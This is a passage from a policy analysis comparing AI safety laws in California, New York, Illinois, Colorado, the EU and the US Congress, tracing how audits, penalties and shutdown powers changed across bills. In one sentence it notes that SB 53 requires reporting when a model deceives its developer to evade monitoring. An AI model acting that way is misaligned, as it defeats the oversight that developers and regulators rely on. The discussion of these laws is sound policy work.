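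Transformer found it ironic that these recommendations mostly mirrored the bill Newsom had vetoed. The recommendations on disclosure, incident reports, whistleblowers and outside checks all had counterparts in SB 1047. But the report's eight principles do not include a ban on releasing dangerous models or a shutdown requirement, and Transformer noted that the group barely discussed legal liability.

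### SB 53

SB 53 began as a small bill to protect whistleblowers and plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers that had also been part of SB 1047. The state Senate passed that version 37 to 0 in May 2025. After the working group reported, Wiener added duties for developers, though the bill was later scaled back.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
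| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow one that meets a standard of reasonable care | Publish and follow one, with the standards left to the company |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
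| Shutdown | Developer must be able to carry one out | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |

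The reporting rules differ in more than their deadlines. Under SB 1047, developers would have had to report the theft or escape of a model if it raised the risk of critical harm. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they must report theft or loss of control of a model only if it results in death or injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which developers must report if it materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

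SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because it lets the state fine a large developer even if nobody gets hurt. The developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, making misleading statements about risk or breaking its own safety plan. Under SB 1047, the state could have claimed percentage penalties only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. Smaller developers that pass SB 53's computing threshold must also report incidents, but the fines don't apply to them.

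Much of this came from the working group. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces a letter in which the bill's sponsors matched four duties to passages of the group's report: publishing a safety plan, publishing risk assessment results before release, reporting incidents, and protecting whistleblowers who reveal dangers that may not break any law. The report also supported updating the thresholds. SB 53 originally would have let the attorney general do this by regulation, but the final law only requires the state's technology department to recommend changes to the legislature.

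The revenue threshold conflicts with the report's advice. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against thresholds based on company size, since small companies can build powerful models. Trade groups quoted that passage in opposing the bill.

The audits were the most important part of the report left out of the final law. SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but amendments published on September 5, 2025 removed that requirement, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The amendments also took contractors out of the whistleblower protections and narrowed the incidents that developers had to report. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that these and other changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". The Senate accepted the amended bill 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

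The law took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Only the attorney general can sue for the fines. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own safety plan called for. OpenAI denied the accusation. The group could make it because the plan was public, but outside groups can see only what a company publishes. The state's emergency services office must begin publishing yearly summaries of incident reports in 2027.

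### Why the second bill became law

One explanation is that SB 1047 made SB 53 look moderate, and some direct evidence supports this. Anthropic supported SB 53 and praised it for relying on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The Assembly committee's staff also described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor". But Anthropic had been fairly favorable to SB 1047 by the end, so the comparison probably didn't change its position much.

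The comparison did not win over most organized opponents. The state's chamber of commerce and two technology trade groups thanked Wiener for his amendments but refused to support SB 53 without more of them. Several others opposed it outright. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told Transformer that "some of these folks are just never going to be happy". Transformer also wrote that lobbyists might persuade Newsom that SB 53 was too similar to the bill he had rejected. In that case SB 1047 would have hurt its successor's chances.

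A better case for SB 1047's usefulness is that vetoing it led Newsom to make commitments. He had to justify rejecting a popular bill on a danger he said was real, so he promised a better one and appointed experts to design it. Once they had reported, a bill built on their advice was hard for him to refuse. Transformer made this argument before he signed SB 53, so it isn't hindsight. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as a response to the experts' report. In it, Wiener thanks Newsom for convening the group and for "working with us to refine the legislation".

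This requires a governor who feels bound by his promise but, unlike a contrast effect, doesn't require anyone to find SB 53 mild. Newsom might have commissioned a study anyway, since in 2023 he had ordered state agencies to examine the risks of AI. But he would have been less likely to ask for one on the largest developers, and Wiener would have been less likely to have such a good text to build on.

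The opposite explanation is that SB 1047 delayed safety rules by a year and mobilized the industry. If Wiener had introduced something like SB 53 in 2024, Newsom might have signed it, and its requirements would have taken effect in January 2025. But no such bill was before the legislature that year. SB 1047 did not crowd out narrow AI rules in general. In the month before the veto, Newsom signed 17 other AI bills, including one that requires developers to publish information about their training data. The delay also did limited harm, because most large developers were already publishing safety plans, though inconsistently.

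SB 1047 probably contributed to the AI industry's political spending, but it is hard to tell how much. In August 2025 Meta launched a political fund in California, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed another fund, Leading the Future. Politico reported the same month that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic connections over the previous year. SB 1047 had shown these companies that a legislature could pass strict rules. However, they would have had good reasons to spend even without it, because state legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024 and an attempt in Congress to block state AI laws had just failed.

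The new money did not stop SB 53, but it may have weakened the bill, since the amendments that removed the audits came only weeks later. No public record shows whether the funds, the lobbyists or Newsom's staff influenced those amendments most.

The third explanation is that Wiener asked for less. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) reports that he tailored the bill to win Newsom's support. This explanation fits the contents of the two bills better than Newsom's veto message does. Newsom had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and ignored where a model is used. SB 53 kept the same computing threshold, put its main duties on even fewer companies, and made no distinction by use either. If those had been his decisive objections, one would expect him to have vetoed SB 53 too. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 did not tell companies how safe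 a model had to be or expose them to penalties in proportion to their spending.

So Newsom probably signed the bill because Wiener had narrowed it, but the earlier bill and its veto are much of the reason there was a frontier bill to sign. Wiener may not have had to narrow it so far. Newsom might have accepted audits starting in 2030, when he would have been out of office for three years, but the final amendments removed them, so he never had to decide.

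### Did the industry get what it wanted?

Transformer's main criticism of SB 53 was that, without audits, its enforcement relied more on trust than on verification. A company writes its own safety plan, decides whether it has followed the plan, and can change the plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Unless an employee speaks up, the state may never learn of a violation. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that could face it, and a far smaller share for Google or Meta.

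Anthropic wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". To critics, this shows that the law requires nothing new. Anthropic replied that without a law, competition would give companies a growing incentive to cut back their safety programs. This is reasonable, because a promise that a company can quietly drop is worth less than one it must keep or publicly revise. But how much a legal duty to follow a plan helps depends on how good the plan is.

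The companies also failed to get several things they asked for. In August 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they signed the European Union's voluntary code for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law is much narrower, letting the emergency services office accept a federal rule in place of California's incident reporting only if that rule is roughly as strict or stricter. Trade groups also wanted companies to have 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine, but the law does not allow this.

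On balance, the industry got most of what it wanted on enforcement but failed to prevent a law. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and a prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer that SB 53 would not relieve most people's worries about AI, but that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

### New York and Illinois

In his signing statement, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed its own version, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The bill required incident reports within 72 hours and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

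New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments brought most of the text into line with SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. An early version also required yearly outside audits, but the final law does not.

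New York repeated California's pattern more quickly, but Governor Hochul weakened the RAISE Act instead of vetoing it. California's SB 53 seems to have led to the weaker version, since Hochul could point to a milder law that companies already had to follow. New York still kept a shorter deadline than California's.

The Illinois House unanimously passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in May 2026 (Varona 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modeled in significant part on the California and New York laws. Unlike those laws, it requires large developers to hire an independent party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

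| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outside audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

The Illinois figures come from Latham & Watkins, another law firm. According to Dougherty (2026), Illinois legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

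### The return of the audits

The audit requirements are the best evidence in this case for a ratchet, in which a first law makes later, stronger laws easier to pass. California's legislature approved them in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill, and the legislature dropped them from SB 53 a year later. Illinois enacted them ten months after that. The first laws may have helped because an auditor needs a written standard to check a company against. Once California had made developers publish safety plans, Illinois could require auditors to check whether developers followed such plans without first having to define a safe model.

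The order of events only partly supports this. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025, before California had passed SB 53, that legislators in Illinois and New York were already considering bills with yearly audits. So Illinois legislators didn't get the idea from SB 53. In 2026, unlike in 2025, an audit requirement could pass, and no one in the House voted against it. The two earlier laws may have made this easier by settling the other duties, but concern about AI was also growing then.

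The audit requirement that returned in Illinois is also weaker than the one in SB 1047. SB 1047's auditors would have judged whether a developer had met all the bill's safety requirements, including the duty of reasonable care. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors in Illinois check whether a company follows its own standards. A company with a vague safety plan could pass easily.

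In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on independent checks of AI. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state designate organizations that assess AI systems and sets rules for their expertise and independence. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out audits needed to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

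Neither law requires AI companies to hire an auditor, so CBS News' headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, is misleading. SB 813, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, creates a voluntary framework, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. McNerney said the law carried out one of the main recommendations of the governor's experts, which SB 53 had left out. California has therefore begun to build a profession of auditors before requiring anyone to use them, much as federal research in the 1960s prepared for the air quality standards of 1970.

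These laws are good evidence against the claim that a narrow law relieves the pressure for more legislation. SB 53 did not satisfy McNerney or the legislators in Illinois, and Newsom signed further laws on the same subject within a year. The laws are weaker evidence that SB 53 caused the later steps. Newsom cited "recent incidents" as a reason for signing, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), and those incidents could have led him to sign even without an earlier law.

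The companies' positions have also shifted. The Business Software Alliance opposed the 2026 bills because they would create a separate auditing system for California while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI, which a year earlier had asked Newsom to let developers meet state requirements through other agreements, supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements. Like the carmakers that accepted federal limits in 1965, it may prefer one national rule to fifty state rules.

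## Comprehensive AI laws in Colorado and the European Union

California's governor vetoed a broad AI bill and signed a narrow one a year later. Colorado's governor signed a broad bill, but legislators replaced it two years later, before any company had to comply. The European Union's AI Act is broader than either state's law. In July 2026, the EU postponed the act's largest set of duties six days before they were due to start. Colorado and the EU both cut back their sweeping laws before they fully applied.

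### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about a Colorado resident. It classed these systems as high-risk when the decisions concerned education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. The act aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or impact that disfavors people because of their race, sex, age, disability or a similar trait. A company could violate it without intending to discriminate.

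Colorado's act would have required both developers, who make these systems, and deployers, who use them to make decisions, to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. Developers would have had to tell deployers what kind of data they had trained the system on, what its limits were and how they had tested it for bias. Deployers would have had to run a risk management program and assess each system's impact every year. They would also have had to tell people when AI was involved in a decision, explain unfavorable decisions and offer an appeal. A company that discovered discrimination would have had 90 days to report it to the state's attorney general, the only official who could enforce the act.

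Sponsors introduced Colorado's AI bill on April 10, 2024, and four weeks later it had passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

### A signature with reservations

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former entrepreneur, signed the bill on May 17. In a letter to legislators, he complained of a "complex compliance regime" and urged them to "significantly improve" the law before its duties began in February 2026, Pluribus News reported. He had told reporters he was comfortable with the bill because there was ample time to change it. He also wanted federal rules instead of a patchwork of state ones, and his office later told the Reason Foundation that a strong national policy superseding state law would be best.

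Business groups had lined up against the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto, arguing that legislators had rushed it. The Colorado Technology Association complained to Polis that the definition of AI could describe all software, and that people could appeal any decision they disliked, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). A week after the signing, groups representing thousands of companies wrote in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that legislators had left most of their concerns unaddressed. (AFSA is a trade association for consumer lenders.)

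Some consumer advocates thought the law was too weak. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, disliked its enforcement provisions and its exemption for small businesses. But he told The Colorado Sun that it was "as good as I could hope for", because it originated in model legislation by Workday, a company that makes human resources software. Workday said it had not engaged with Colorado's legislators, and it congratulated Polis on the law. A similar bill in Connecticut failed that year, reportedly after a veto threat.

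### Postponement, a lawsuit and a new law

In a special session in August 2025, legislators could agree only on a new start date for the act, June 30, 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. A working group that Polis had convened then spent about six months on a replacement. In March 2026 he published its framework, which no longer required bias audits or detailed plans for reducing bias and focused instead on notices. His office said that industry and consumer advocates broadly supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

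On April 9, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 act, arguing among other things that it compelled speech, was too vague and regulated companies outside Colorado. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. It argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department's intervention was the Trump administration's first court action to limit state regulation of AI.

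Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to defend the act, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause. On April 27 a magistrate judge barred enforcement until two weeks after the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, which the company had not yet filed. Legislators replaced the act before any court ruled on whether it was constitutional.

The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, took two weeks from introduction to signature. Polis signed it on May 14, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its lead Senate sponsor, Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, was also the lead sponsor of the 2024 act.

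The lawsuit can't be the reason the new law is weaker, because Polis had published the framework before xAI sued. But it may have reduced the bargaining power of anyone who wanted a stronger law. Until the judge's order, the 2024 act would have applied from June 30 if legislators did nothing. After the order, Colorado would have had no enforceable AI law for the time being if they failed to agree.

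### What survived in Colorado

The table compares the 2024 act with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Provision | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Risk management program | Required of deployers | Dropped |
| Impact assessments | Every year and after major changes | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
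| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | Required in general | Dropped as a general duty |
| Developers' documentation for deployers | Included tests for bias | Uses, data types, limits and instructions |
| Notice that AI will influence a decision | Required | Kept, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an unfavorable decision | Main reasons and AI's role | The decision and AI's role, within 30 days |
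| Correction of wrong personal data | Required | Kept |
| Appeal | Human review if technically feasible | Human review if commercially reasonable |

The new act weakens the right to human review in one respect and strengthens it in another. It requires review where "commercially reasonable" rather than where "technically feasible", so a company can more easily refuse by citing cost. But it also requires a trained reviewer who can overturn the decision, considers the underlying evidence and does not default to the system's output, whereas the 2024 act did not define human review.

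The 2026 act also confirms that people can sue both developers and deployers under the state's existing discrimination laws, and it tells courts to divide the fault between them. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. The act generally voids contract terms that shift one company's liability for discrimination to the other, so a software maker usually can't use its sales contract to make an employer pay all the damages.

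Enforcement looks limited. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, a rule that expires in 2030. For the first fiscal year, legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### Refinement or retreat?

Supporters have a fair case that the new law refines the old one. Reed Smith (2026) reported that they told a Senate committee an unusual mix of interests had put hundreds of hours into it. Colorado Senate Democrats said it would enact many of the group's recommendations. If an AI system turns someone down for a loan, that person will still learn that the system was involved, and can still correct the data and ask for a human decision.

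The 2026 act, however, does less than the 2024 act to prevent discrimination. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) contrasts the 2024 act's steps to prevent discrimination with the 2026 act's focus on notice. Suppose a hiring system rejects older applicants twice as often as equally qualified younger ones. Under the 2024 act, the employer would have had to look for such patterns every year and report any discrimination it found. Under the 2026 act, each rejected applicant gets a notice and can ask for a review, but nobody has to compare the two groups. An applicant who sees only her own rejection is unlikely to notice the pattern.

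### Did the 2024 act delay a narrower law?

Nobody in Colorado could use any of these rights in March 2026, nearly two years after Polis signed the act. A law limited to notice, correction and appeal might have been in force by then. Colorado's new act will take effect a year after California's law for frontier developers did.

But there is little sign that a law limited to those rights could have passed in 2024. Connecticut's experience suggests that the alternative to a broad law might have been no law. The broad bill also didn't stop all other work on AI, since Colorado's legislature expanded its AI task force in the same session. In 2026 the legislature shelved three bills that would have restricted police access to potentially identifying data, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but nothing connects their failure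 to the rewrite.

There is better evidence that the 2024 act set a floor for later legislation. The technology association had objected to the right to appeal, yet the 2026 act includes a version of it. Once Polis signed the broad law, its opponents needed new legislation to escape it, much as carmakers did after 1970. A law with no consumer rights would have been hard to pass. So the broad act probably secured rights that business groups would not have conceded otherwise, although it did not secure the duty to look for bias.

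The act also gave lenders, employers, landlords and insurers a reason to fight the same law, because it applied to all of them. In December 2025 an executive order by President Trump singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of harmful state regulation, and four months later the Justice Department challenged the act in court. Its equal protection claim targeted the duty to prevent discrimination, so a law that required only notices would have given the department much less to challenge.

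### The AI Act's tiers and timetable

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. It sorts uses of AI by risk:

- It bans some uses outright, such as systems that manipulate people in harmful ways, and social scoring, which penalizes people in one part of life for their behavior in another.
- It allows high-risk uses under strict conditions. These include AI for hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices.
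- It requires disclosure for some other uses, including chatbots and deepfakes.
- It leaves the rest, such as spam filters, almost entirely alone.

The duties for high-risk systems fall mainly on the companies that develop them. Developers must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and make the systems accurate and secure. Before selling a system, they must assess whether it complies, and in some cases an outside body must take part in the assessment.

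The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents, so this part of the act resembles California's law.

The EU always planned to start the duties in stages. The new dates in the amended timetable below come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

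| Part of the act | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Ban on AI for making sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
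| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

### The digital omnibus

The amendment is part of the digital omnibus, a package that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed on November 19, 2025, to simplify EU digital laws. Parliament approved the final text on June 16, 2026, and the member states' governments did so on June 29. It entered into force on July 27. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* describes the timing as "the very last minute".

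The regulation's main reasons for the delay are that the technical standards for high-risk systems and the national authorities that would supervise those systems were not ready in time. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement of the act. Without a standard, it has to decide for itself how accurate a hiring system must be, for example, and a regulator may later disagree. The regulation concludes that keeping the original date would have raised costs significantly and without justification.

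The Commission had proposed a more flexible delay. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidance were available, and no later than the dates in the table. The final law fixed the start at those latest dates, which gave companies certainty but prevents the duties from starting earlier if the standards are ready.

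The delay also extends a permanent exemption to more systems. A high-risk system that is on the market before the rules for it take effect does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly. A hiring system that goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay on sale unchanged, while under the original timetable it would have had to comply. Companies update software often, so many systems may lose the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

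Other changes reduced duties. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but must take measures to support that understanding. AI in machinery moves from the act's direct requirements to the machinery law, and the Commission must add equivalent rules to that law by August 2028.

But the omnibus also strengthened parts of the act. It added the ban on AI for making sexual images without consent, which covers "nudifier" apps and general systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such use. It also made the EU's AI Office solely responsible for supervising many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For those systems, the office can inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company cooperate.

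### Why some parts started on time

The rules for general-purpose models and the bans took effect early, while the high-risk duties were delayed, seemingly because they required more work beforehand. A ban on social scoring needs no technical standard. Developers of general-purpose models can rely on a voluntary code of practice until standards exist, and the Commission alone supervises them. The high-risk duties needed working authorities in 27 countries and detailed standards for many industries. Many of Dodd–Frank's limits on banks were late for a similar reason.

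The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, but for the first year the AI Office could not fine anyone who broke them. Its power to fine began on August 2, 2026, and the omnibus did not postpone it (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

The rules for general-purpose models are also evidence against the claim that a sweeping bill crowds out narrow rules. They were not in the Commission's original 2021 proposal. Legislators added them during the negotiations, after ChatGPT had made such models famous. A separate law proposed in early 2023 would probably not have applied much sooner, because it would have had to go through the whole legislative process. The broad bill was already under negotiation, so legislators could add narrow rules to it.

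### The liability directive

The AI liability directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, is the strongest candidate for a narrow rule that the AI Act crowded out. It would have helped people suing over harm from AI by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

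The AI Act probably contributed to the delay. The directive borrowed the act's definitions, so legislators largely waited for the act's final text. By the time they had it, European politics had turned towards cutting regulation, and opponents could argue that companies already had enough new duties.

However, the directive also depended on the act, because courts would often have found a company at fault for breaking the act's rules. Without the act, the directive would have been a different and weaker law. Part of its purpose survived in a 2024 revision of the EU's product liability rules, which extended them to software, including AI, and which member states must apply from December 9, 2026. The directive may well have failed because of the act's timing, but the lack of agreement among governments explains its failure at least as well.

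### Has the EU retreated?

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) defends the omnibus as a way to help companies while keeping the act's main provisions and risk-based approach. National Law Review (2026) similarly warns companies not to treat it as a broad pause. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, agrees that little of substance has changed, but considers this a failure. She thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gained time.

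The delay is therefore the main reason to call it a retreat. People will go without the protections in hiring, credit and policing for 16 more months, and some systems will never be subject to the duties. This is mild compared with Colorado, since the duty to check high-risk systems for bias is still law. If the regulation's stated reasons are sincere, the delay might even improve compliance, because companies will have standards to follow.

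The act's breadth made the delay easier to obtain, because one amendment could postpone the duties for hiring, education, credit, policing and infrastructure together, while separate laws would have needed separate amendments. But legislators also used the same amendment to ban nudifier apps. Companies seeking relief needed a law passed before the deadline, so supporters of the act could have demanded concessions in return. The public record does not show whether the ban was one of them.

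Under the regulation, the Commission is to have guidance and other support ready in time to avoid further delays. The regulation does not prevent legislators from postponing the high-risk duties again before December 2027.

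## Pause proposals and the bills in the US Congress, 2023 to 2026

Unlike Colorado and the European Union, the US Congress had no broad AI law to cut back. By early December 2026 it had passed nothing on frontier developers, though members of both parties had written bills, some of which would let the government order a company to stop running a dangerous model. Between 2023 and 2026 campaigners, and later some AI industry leaders, called for pauses, bans and slowdowns. If sweeping demands widen the Overton window, some of their content should appear in the bills after the demands were made.

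### Two timelines

| Date | Sweeping demands | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter for a six-month pause | |
| May 2025 | | TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law; House votes to suspend state AI laws for ten years |
| July 2025 | | Senate removes the suspension |
| September 2025 | | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduce a bill on testing advanced AI |
| October 2025 | Statement for a ban on superintelligence | |
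| June 2026 | | Obernolte and Trahan publish a 269-page draft |
| July 2026 | Letter from AI company employees (July 28) | FRONTIER Act (July 21) and AI Kill Switch Act (by July 23) |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown | Senators negotiate a bill with power to block models |
| November 2026 | Amodei proposes waits of 60 to 90 days | Outline of the SAFE AI Act |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, organized the March 2023 letter. Its signers asked all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. No major lab stopped training such models. In October 2025 the institute organized a shorter, more severe statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at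 nearly every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

The demands of 2026 came from inside the industry. In *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. He opposes a general pause, but in November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

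The best-known AI law that Congress passed in these years, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, is narrow. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it 409 to 2. Two years of talk about pauses evidently did not stop it, but it isn't much of a test of whether sweeping proposals crowd out incremental rules, because it puts no duties on companies that train powerful models.

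Three days after President Trump signed that law, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This was also a sweeping proposal, but from people who wanted less regulation. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that it would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

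### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

After that defeat, some supporters of preemption began offering federal requirements in exchange for it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had backed the moratorium on state laws, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him. He found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, and in June 2026 they published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

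PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) presents the draft as a way around the obstacles that had hindered earlier comprehensive bills, because it left alone most companies that only use AI. The draft still covered a sweeping range of subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists teacher training, forecasts of job losses, cybersecurity and the liquid cooling of data centers among them.

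Under its central bargain, frontier developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish and follow a safety plan, and hire a government-licensed organization to judge whether the plan was adequate. In return, for three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

Opponents of the three-year preemption draft seem to have judged it by its resemblance to the ten-year moratorium rather than seeing it as a milder alternative. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that favors AI regulation, ran advertisements in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose "a ban on state AI legislation". King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, recounts that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter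 against the preemption clause.

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the bill in about six weeks and introduced it on July 21 as the FRONTIER Act. They dropped most of the material on jobs, education and research, and narrowed the preemption. They also added a power to suspend a dangerous model, which is not in the June summary. The table compares both versions with the SAFE AI Act, which Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined in November.

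| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | SAFE AI Act outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a model | None listed | Commerce Department may suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Emergency authority where the danger is serious and immediate |
| Outside checks | Licensed organizations judge the safety plans of large developers | Audits for large developers; licensed judges of adequacy for the very largest | Yes |
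| State laws | No enforcement of laws on model development for three years | No new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports | States may go further |
| Largest fines | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Civil penalties |

The July figures come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), and the November column comes from *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

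Several critics changed their positions. Bullock had called the June draft "net-negative as written", but King quotes him calling the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nat Purser, who had argued that Sanders's moratorium act was too unwieldy to pass, praised the narrower preemption and the audits in a statement on Capitol Releases. Purser had by then moved from Public Knowledge to AVERI, a group that promotes auditing of AI developers. Public Knowledge also became more favorable, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

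Cutting the bill down also removed some useful narrow measures. The June draft would have protected employees from retaliation for reporting violations of federal AI law, and authorized $100 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

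### Where the power to stop a model came from

The dates suggest that the emergency power to stop a model came from a source other than the sweeping demands, even though it is the closest thing in these bills to a pause and so the provision most likely to have come from them.

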